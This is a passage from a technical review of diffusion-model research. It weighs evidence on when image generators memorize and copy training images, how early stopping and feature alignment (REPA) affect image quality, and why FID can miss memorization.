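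Buchanan and colleagues studied when diffusion models start to memorize in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025). According to *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, they used data from well-separated Gaussian clusters and a denoiser with the form of a Gaussian mixture, and found a sharp transition from generalization to memorization as the denoiser's capacity grew. The largest training set that such a denoiser can memorize grows linearly with its number of parameters.

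*Provable Separations* extends the argument to ordinary neural networks and general smooth densities. It constructs a network that approximates the empirical score with a number of weights roughly proportional to $n$. For the population score, it constructs one whose size does not depend on $n$ but grows like

$$\epsilon^{-d/2\beta},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the allowed error and $\beta$ is the number of times one can differentiate the density. Both errors are averages over noised training examples.

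The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Both network sizes are upper bounds, so a much smaller network might also represent the empirical score. The bound for the population score is too loose to be useful for images, since with $d = 3072$, $\beta = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ it allows $10^{384}$ weights, far more than one per training image.

Comparing slopes gives better support. At noise level $\sigma$, halfway between two training images that are $D$ apart and share all the posterior weight, the exact denoiser has a slope of $D^2/4\sigma^2$ along the line joining them. For $D = 22$ and $\sigma = 1$, this slope is 121, whereas the denoiser of a Gaussian population never has a slope above 1. *Provable Separations* proves corresponding bounds for the score and concludes that penalizing large network weights, which limits steep slopes, should reduce copying. In its experiments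 on Gaussian clusters, such a penalty reduced copying when there were few training examples but harmed the model when there were many.

Removing parts of a trained network had a smaller effect. The same researchers trained a diffusion transformer on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, deleted the 20% of its attention heads that mattered least at low noise, and trained it a little further. Copying fell from 73.8% to 68.6%, and FID improved from 15.5 to 15.1. Deleting heads at random reduced copying more, to 66.9%, but worsened FID to 17.1. Choosing heads by their importance at low noise therefore preserved image quality better than random deletion but did not target memorization.

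### Where the two explanations disagree

Both explanations predict less copying with more data, so that observation cannot separate them. They differ on the following changes.

| Change | If training time is the limit | If capacity is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same network much longer | Copying eventually begins | Copying never begins |
| Enlarge a network that can already store its training set | Copying may start sooner | No difference |
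| Stop a very large network early | New images | Copies, if the images are good |

Favero and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 experiment favours training time over model size as the explanation for when copying begins. Their network had about ten weights for every colour value in its 16,384 training pictures, yet it generated good new pictures before it generated any copies. The same network produced copies later, so a shortage of weights cannot explain why there were none earlier.

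Bonnaire and colleagues varied the width of their U-Nets from 8 to 64 channels and found that the training time needed to generate good images and the time at which copying starts were both inversely proportional to width. The training set size at which the two times coincide therefore stays about the same. For each width, they also estimated a larger training set size above which the network produced almost no copies even after 2 million steps. They interpret this size as the point where the network lacks the capacity to represent the empirical score, though longer training might still produce copies.

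When every network is trained for the same number of steps, it is easy to mistake a limit set by training time for one set by capacity. If the time needed to memorize $n$ training examples is proportional to $n/W$, where $W$ is the network's width, then the largest training set a network memorizes in a fixed number of steps is proportional to $W$, although all the networks might memorize larger sets with more training. A limit set by the number of weights would instead grow roughly like $W^2$.

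Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) measured such a threshold on ImageNet in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*. They trained four U-Nets for each combination of model size (6.7 to 83 million weights) and dataset size (10 to 100,000 pictures), each on a different random training set. Then they estimated how much information a generated picture carries about which network produced it. A picture carries more of this information when the networks copy their training pictures than when they have learned the same distribution.

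The information dropped gradually, over more than a tenfold range of training-set sizes, and the sizes at which it dropped grew roughly in proportion to the network's width. The training-time formula predicts this if all the networks trained for the same number of steps. The comparison is loose because the networks also differed in depth. Pai and colleagues also found a range of training-set sizes where the largest network no longer copied but still produced blurred pictures. The pictures became more realistic as the training set grew further.

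### Sweeps on CIFAR-10

Marion and Wu varied the training set size, network size, batch size and learning rate in otherwise identical experiments. They measured the memorization time as the step where the test loss separates from the training loss. Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying begins somewhat later, with a consistent lag. Marion and Wu measured quality by the lowest *sliced Wasserstein distance* reached before the memorization time. This distance compares two sets of image features by projecting them onto random lines and measuring how far the points of one set must move to match the other.

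| Increase | Range | Memorization time | Best quality before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,048 to 16,384 | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Weights | 3 to 201 million | Earlier | Better |
| Batch size | 16 to 128 | Earlier, in inverse proportion | Worse |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.0004 | Earlier, but less than in proportion | Better |

More data and more weights both improve quality but move the memorization time in opposite directions, so the ratio of weights to images does not determine the outcome. The effects of batch size and learning rate are also hard to derive from existing theory. Wu, Marion and others showed earlier that a large learning rate prevents training from settling on the empirical score, because the loss curves too sharply around it. That argument applies to the end of training, but here the larger learning rates improved the images long before then.

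Two experiments disagree on whether diffusion models memorize after a fixed number of passes through the training data. In Marion and Wu's sweeps, the memorization time was proportional to the number of images divided by the batch size, so the number of passes was constant. In a control experiment, Bonnaire and colleagues put the whole training set in each batch and found that larger training sets required more passes. The groups used different optimizers and very different batch sizes, so the role of repetition may depend on both.

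Marion and Wu found that the distance between the generated and real distributions fell, rose and fell again during training, and so did FID. They had expected the distance to fall and then rise once, together with the test loss. This *double descent* happens over training time, unlike the one that Urfin and colleagues found over network size. It also appeared in the distance to the training pictures, so ordinary overfitting can't explain it. During the rise, the network had a low training loss but generated pictures far from both the training pictures and the real distribution.

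The second fall may reflect copying, since copies score well on both measures, but the rise before it has no accepted explanation. Marion and Wu tested whether networks learn high and low noise levels at different speeds, and found no meaningful pattern in the losses. They point out a similar bump in the FID curve that Bonnaire and colleagues describe as flat, but saw no such bump in their own ImageNet experiments.

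They argue from these results that early stopping and the linear growth of the memorization time largely explain why large models do not copy their training images. They also argue that researchers should now study what a network learns before copying begins and how that makes its images good. This second argument is persuasive, because a long delay does not by itself produce a good image. The first assumes that the linear growth continues for much larger training sets, and it covers only typical images, since deployed models still copy some heavily duplicated ones. The delay also depends on where a network receives its targets, as Song and colleagues showed by enlarging that region.

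### Overfitting without copying

A network can also fit its training shells almost perfectly without copying. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* proves this for kernel methods, which describe very wide, "lazy" networks. The theory assumes a separate model for each noise level and a number of examples that grows in proportion to the dimension $d$. The table shows what the denoiser returns as training continues, for data with mean zero and an average variance of $v$ per coordinate.

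| Training time | Noised training example | Noised new example | Error on new examples, per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $d$ | Linearly filtered input | Linearly filtered input | Lowest |
| A higher power of $d$ | The original example | Zero | $v$ |
| Beyond every power of $d$ | The original example | The nearest training example | $2v$ |

In the *generalizing* regime, the model learns the covariance of the training set, starting with the directions of largest variance, and behaves like a Wiener filter. In the *overfitting* regime, it is a linear function plus a separate correction around each training example $x_i$. The linear part treats the whole input as noise, so its score is $-z/\sigma_t^2$, which corresponds to a denoiser that always returns zero, the mean of the data. On the shell around $x_i$, the correction adds $\alpha_t x_i/\sigma_t^2$, and the sum is exactly the training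 target. The training loss therefore vanishes, but the model no longer represents the covariance it learned earlier.

In the *memorizing* regime, the model matches the empirical denoiser everywhere. Its error on a new example doubles because it returns an unrelated training example instead of the mean. The two examples are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so the squared distance between them is about the sum of their squared lengths.

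The overfitting regime is an extreme form of selective underfitting. The paper proves that sampling runs stay nearly perpendicular to every training example, so they never reach the regions where the local corrections apply. The samples follow a Gaussian distribution set by the linear part of the score. The proof covers training times up to about $d^{7/6}$, which includes the generalizing regime and the start of overfitting.

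These samples are new but poor. If the denoiser returns zero along the whole sampling path, the sampling equation becomes $dx/d\sigma = x/\sigma$, and every path shrinks to the mean. For images, every sample would be the same grey average. Even at the best stopping time, the samples contain no information about the data beyond its mean and covariance.

The theory also predicts that copying begins much later than it does in experiments. In the theory, copying requires a training time longer than any power of $d$, whereas U-Nets begin to copy after a time proportional to the number of images. The difference could arise because the theory's assumptions exclude networks that learn their own features and images that vary in relatively few directions.

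### Bias before the test loss rises

A common early-stopping rule is to stop training when the test loss is lowest. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, show that a model may already be biased toward its training data by then. They trained U-Nets on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA faces and used each to generate images from the same noise. The networks' images first became more alike, then began to diverge well before the test loss reached its minimum. Some came to resemble faces in their own network's training set. The one-third test detected almost no copying, with an average copy rate below 0.1% at every checkpoint.

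How can a network improve on new images while moving toward its training images? Write $D$ for the population denoiser, $D_\theta$ for the network and $x$ for the clean image. Then

$$\|D_\theta - x\|^2 = \|D_\theta - D\|^2 + 2\,(D_\theta - D)\cdot(D - x) + \|D - x\|^2 .$$

For new images, the middle term averages to zero because $D$ is the mean of all the clean images that could have produced the input. For training images, the network can make the term negative by shifting its output from $D$ toward the image it was trained on. Both this shift and a better approximation of $D$ lower the training loss, but only the better approximation lowers the test loss.

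Garnier-Brun and colleagues confirmed the same kind of split for a different loss, using artificial sequences for which they could compute the exact population denoiser. A four-level tree of random rules generated each 16-symbol sequence, with low-level rules relating nearby symbols and high-level rules relating distant ones. A transformer learned the low-level rules first, and these were the same whichever sample it trained on. When it had too little data to determine the next level, it approximated that level from its training examples, which improved its predictions but also biased them. The biased phase was wide with 5,000 training sequences, narrower with 12,000 and negligible with 70,000.

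They also added noise to training and held-out sequences, denoised both, and measured how much of each original remained, using the exact population denoiser as a baseline. Relative to that baseline, the network recovered both kinds equally well before the biased phase. When the test loss reached its minimum, the network recovered training sequences clearly better than held-out ones, although it had improved on both.

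The bias does not require a neural network. A simple formula with one adjustable width, which concentrates probability around the training sequences, also produced samples too close to those sequences at the width that minimized test loss.

Favero and colleagues ran a similar comparison with two sets of 2,048 faces and described the networks as diverging when memorization begins. Garnier-Brun and colleagues averaged over 15 networks, whose individual curves varied considerably, so a single pair might not show that the divergence starts earlier. Stopping at the lowest test loss seems to prevent copies in these experiments, but the samples still depend on who is in the training set, which matters for private data.

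### Which region does training change?

Longer training changes the learned score both on the training shells and outside them. Bonnaire and colleagues measured training and test loss at a noise level of $\sigma \approx 0.14$, or $t = 0.12$. The lowest possible training loss at this noise level is practically zero, so as training loss keeps falling, the model fits the empirical score more closely in the supervision region. A held-out face with this much noise lies outside the shells if it differs from its nearest training face by more than about 0.05 per pixel, as nearly all held-out faces should. The rise in test loss therefore reflects a change in the learned score outside the shells.

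A rise in test loss shows that the network is moving away from the population score on held-out inputs, but not necessarily toward the empirical score. In the kernel theory, the test loss rises because the denoiser falls back to the mean, and the loss plateaus before the model outputs any training example for a new input. Further training during the plateau changes the fit only around the training examples.

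Garnier-Brun and colleagues' CelebA networks also changed on both kinds of input. At low and middle noise, the outputs of two networks with separate training sets began to diverge near the start of the biased phase. From then on, the size of the difference depended on whether the noised face came from one of the training sets. This shows a growing dependence on the training data, but the comparison is again between networks, not with the empirical score.

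None of these experiments tracks the distance between the learned score and the empirical score at sampling states over the course of training. The nearest evidence comes from Song and colleagues' 20-dimensional example, which used fresh draws from the population, and from Kaiser and Kollmann, who compared image features. A direct measurement would need the same sampling states at every checkpoint, because the states a network visits change as it learns. If the distance stayed large until the memorization time and then fell at intermediate noise levels, early stopping would work by keeping the network from fitting the empirical score in the extrapolation region. If the distance fell steadily from early in training, copying would instead begin when this gradual change crossed a threshold.

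## Does a closer fit to the training score give better images?

Larger models fit the empirical score more closely on noised training images, and they also tend to make better images. Song and colleagues split this relation into two steps. More compute lowers the error in the supervision region, and the training method determines what FID a model reaches at a given error. They write

$$\text{FID} = f(\mathcal{L}),$$

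where $\mathcal{L}$ is the same weighted score error on noised training images that they used to compare model sizes. Unlike the raw training loss, it is zero for a perfect fit.

The function $f$ depends on the training recipe, meaning the architecture and any additional loss terms. Song and colleagues call it the extrapolation function because they attribute differences in FID at equal $\mathcal{L}$ to how the network behaves outside the supervision region.

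### Fitting the lines

The estimate of $f$ comes from plotting FID against $\mathcal{L}$ and drawing a straight line for each recipe. All the models generate ImageNet images at 256 by 256 pixels, and each is plotted after 200,000, 300,000 and 400,000 training steps.

| Recipes | Model sizes | Points per line |
|---|---|---|
| SiT with feature alignment at four strengths, including none | S, B | 6 |
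| SiT | S, B, L | 9 |
| U-Net with attention, U-Net without | XS, S, B, L | 12 |

They plot the FID values but do not print them. A lower line means a better FID at the same error.

Any set of results fits the equation if every recipe may have its own $f$. The testable claim is that one line covers different model sizes and training lengths, so that a small network trained for long and a large one trained briefly have the same FID when they have the same error. Six points from two model sizes are a weak test of that. FID also can't be negative, so a falling line has to bend unless FID and the error reach zero together. And FID does not always fall with the loss, as the double descent in Marion and Wu's CIFAR-10 runs showed.

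### What feature alignment changes

The idea of separating the two steps came from REPA, a method that *Representation Alignment for Generation* (2024) introduced to speed up training. The network denoises as usual, but an extra term pulls its internal features toward those that a pretrained image encoder computes from the clean image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{denoising}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{P}\sum_{n=1}^{P}\cos\bigl(y_n,\, g(h_n)\bigr).$$

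Here $y_n$ is the encoder's feature vector for the $n$-th of $P$ image patches, $h_n$ is the diffusion network's vector for that patch at an intermediate layer, and $g$ is a small network that maps $h_n$ to the encoder's feature space. Sampling uses neither the encoder nor $g$.

Song and colleagues used REPA to align the eighth layer of SiT with DINOv2, varying the weight $\lambda$ of the alignment loss from 0 to 1. Networks trained with and without REPA learned nearly the same score on noised training images, but their scores differed much more on the states visited during sampling. REPA also lowered the FID reached at a given training loss.

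REPA lowers FID substantially. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers*, trained SiT-B for 400,000 steps and got an FID of 35.15 without REPA and 22.39 with it. REPA also improved a distance that does not use Inception features. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, an improved version of REPA lowered FID from 11.40 to 7.71, so the benefit is not limited to ImageNet. After 100,000 steps, SiT-B with this version had a better FID (37.7) than the much larger SiT-XL without it (42.5), although larger networks normally reach a lower loss.

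The comparison by region lacks a baseline. Two networks trained without REPA from different random weights would probably also differ more on sampling states, because training constrains them less there. Song and colleagues do not report the size of that difference, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from REPA.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether the loss explains the gain. They continued training SiT-B from a checkpoint with 10,000 steps of ordinary training, in fourteen separate runs of 50,000 steps, varying which encoder features they used as the target and which layer they aligned. FID ranged from 2.0 points worse than without alignment to 22.7 points better. Denoising loss on held-out data was almost uncorrelated with FID across these runs (rank correlation −0.04).

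This supports the claim that image quality depends on something the average loss does not capture. But it is less clear that the edge of the training shells is the deciding factor. Noised held-out images lie outside the shells for most of the schedule, so a change across the whole extrapolation region should show up in the held-out loss. REPA's effect may be specific to the states that samplers reach, or it may help at some noise levels and hurt at others, so that it does not show up in the average.

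Wang, Chen and colleagues explain the gain without dividing the input space into regions. They measured how well a linear map from an unaligned network's features could predict what each encoder layer adds to the one below. When SiT-B was trained only on denoising, its features explained about 20% of the variance for layer 3 but under 5% for layers 9 and 12, even after 400,000 steps. Alignment helped most where the network lacked this content, with a rank correlation of 0.92, while a standard measure of feature similarity ranked the runs in nearly the reverse order. Both accounts could be right, since the features that the network does not learn from denoising alone might change the score mainly on sampling states.

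REPA's benefit also depends on the stage of training. In *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the gradients of the two loss terms in SiT-XL. At low noise, the gradients pointed in similar directions for the first 200,000 steps, were nearly perpendicular until 400,000, and then opposed each other. Dropping the alignment term at 400,000 steps improved the later FID, while dropping it at 100,000 made it worse. The lines of Song and colleagues cover only the middle stage. Even in that stage, Wang, Chen and colleagues improved an aligned SiT-B's FID at 400,000 steps from 20.4 to 18.8 by turning alignment off at 250,000. A line fitted to REPA with constant strength may therefore not hold for longer training.

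### Equal loss, different images

Other training choices also weaken the link between loss and FID. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares optimizers on CelebA faces. The best and worst losses differ by only 1.8%, but FID ranges from 6.3 to 15.3, and the optimizer with the third-lowest loss has the worst FID. Song and colleagues' framework can account for this by treating the optimizer as part of the recipe, but then the loss is little help in choosing a recipe.

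A difference in FID at equal loss need not come from extrapolation, either. *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that networks trained to predict different quantities, such as the clean image or the noise, reach nearly equal denoising errors but still differ in FID. Which of two such networks has the lower error switches near one end of the noise schedule. Two models with the same $\mathcal{L}$ can therefore make their errors at different noise levels. This alone could shift a line of FID against loss, even if all the errors are in the supervision region.

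FID is also an unreliable measure of how accurate the score itself is. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) added random perturbations to a network's score and found that FID varied sharply and unpredictably with the size of the perturbations.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

Song and colleagues found that, at the same error, networks that rely more on convolution have a better FID. U-Nets without attention had the best FID and transformers the worst. At equal compute, however, transformers reached a much lower error, which outweighed this disadvantage. Song and colleagues suggest that this is why large diffusion models have moved to transformers.

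Comparing U-Nets with and without attention is cleaner than comparing U-Nets with transformers, because the two architectures differ in much more than convolution. For example, a U-Net also processes the image at several resolutions and passes fine detail directly to its later layers.

The compute disadvantage may come from these particular U-Nets, whose design dates from 2021, rather than from convolution in general. *DiCo* (2025) presents a purely convolutional network that outperforms diffusion transformers on ImageNet and runs faster. In *Attentive Convolution* (2025), replacing the attention layers of SiT-B with a convolutional operation lowered FID from 8.01 to 7.15, with REPA in both cases, and sped up sampling by 18%. Song and colleagues also cite convolutional models that surpass plain diffusion transformers, and say the designers of those models balanced the two kinds of efficiency.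 But a better FID alone does not show whether a network fits the training score more closely or extrapolates better from the same fit, so placing these newer networks on the plot would require measuring $\mathcal{L}$.

### Should similar pictures get similar scores?

Song and colleagues propose lowering the line through perception-aligned training, the principle that a network should give similar outputs for inputs that look alike to people. They reason that a sampler outside the shells in effect interpolates between training images, and two images can be close in pixel distance without being similar in content. They count three groups of methods as applications: training in a latent space that reflects perception, aligning internal features as REPA does, and using convolution, whose locality and equivariance suit images.

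Their illustration has four training points on a horizontal line, with triangles at $-1$ and $-0.2$ and squares at $0.2$ and $1$. They "arbitrarily" define two points as perceptually close if they lie in the same direction from the origin, so the two triangles are close to each other, as are the two squares. An ordinary network trained on the coordinates $(x, y)$ generated samples between $-0.2$ and $0.2$, which mix triangle and square. A network trained on $(r, \cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, the distance from the origin and the direction, instead generated samples between points of the same shape. So did a kernel regression that used these coordinates as features, and a network with a built-in symmetry along the radius. All the models fitted the four training points almost perfectly and differed only away from them.

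The result follows from the distances between the points. In the original coordinates, the two inner points are 0.4 apart and points of the same shape are 0.8 apart. In the new coordinates, points of the same shape are still 0.8 apart, but the inner points are 2 apart because $\cos\theta$ is $-1$ for one and $1$ for the other. The experiment shows that these models fill gaps between points that are close in the coordinates they use. It can't show that coordinates based on human perception are the right ones for images, because Song and colleagues chose the definition of closeness and built it into the models. If they had called points alike when they are equally far from the origin, the ordinary network would have been the aligned one.

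Song and colleagues also formulated the principle after the methods it covers had succeeded, so those successes don't test it independently. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) came closer to an independent test in *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*. They took 13 autoencoders, which compress images into latent spaces. For each autoencoder, they paired each image with a near neighbour in the latent space, decoded the point halfway between them, and computed the FID of all the decoded images. This measure involves no diffusion model, yet it correlated at 0.82 to 0.92 with the FID of diffusion models trained in the same spaces. A simpler version that used straight-line midpoints still correlated at about 0.8.

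In latent spaces built only for accurate reconstruction, the nearest neighbour often showed something unrelated, and the midpoint decoded to an invalid image. This fits the principle well, though the autoencoders differ in many other ways. The diffusion loss correlated with FID at only 0.20 to 0.37, but losses in different latent spaces are not on a common scale, which weakens this evidence against the loss.

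For internal features, it is hard to say what "perceptual" means. If it meant recognizing what a picture shows, encoders that classify images better should help more. *What matters for Representation Alignment?* (Singh, Leng and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 encoders and found that classification accuracy hardly predicted the FID of the aligned model (absolute correlation 0.26). A much better predictor (above 0.84) was how much more similar an encoder's features were for neighbouring patches than for distant ones. Mixing more information about the whole image into DINOv2's patch features raised their accuracy from 70.7% to 78.5% but worsened FID from 19.2 to 25.4. Even SIFT and HOG, hand-designed descriptors of local edges, improved training somewhat. Spatial structure could also be called perceptual, but then the principle did not predict which encoders would work.

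The methods may not share one mechanism either. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports that REPA still helps when the diffusion model already works in a pretrained encoder's feature space, and concludes that the two methods complement each other. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that patch-by-patch alignment does not always carry over from latent-space models to pixel-space models. A direct test of the principle would measure whether REPA makes a network's scores more alike for pictures that people judge similar, and whether the networks with the largest change also improve most in FID.

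### A perfect copier would have the best line

A network that has learned the empirical score everywhere generates only copies of training images. Its $\mathcal{L}$ is zero, and copying does not worsen its FID, so it would sit in the ideal corner of the plot, with a perfect fit and excellent "extrapolation". The decomposition therefore measures only fidelity, and a recipe could lower its line on the plot partly by steering samples toward training images.

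Researchers knew of this weakness before diffusion models became popular. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019) found that FID did not respond to memorization that another measure detected. In a large image-generation competition, *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) found a correlation above 0.95 between a model's FID and the distance of its images from the training set, so models with better scores generally produced images closer to the training data. Part of this correlation does not come from copying, since any model that makes more realistic images gets closer to real ones. FID can also improve while a model overfits. *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026) reports that, for a diffusion model of plankton images, FID against validation images kept improving after the validation loss had begun to rise.

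FID rises when a model copies a few images far too often, because that reduces variety. In *From Modes to Memories* (2026), a CIFAR-10 model trained with heavily duplicated images had an FID of 26.46, compared with 3.90 for a control model. Excluding its copies of those images lowered its FID to 4.70.

Song and colleagues do not report testing whether the models on their lines copy training images. Widespread copying is unlikely after such short training, but with a longer run or a smaller training set, researchers would need to test for it before treating a lower line as evidence of better generalization.
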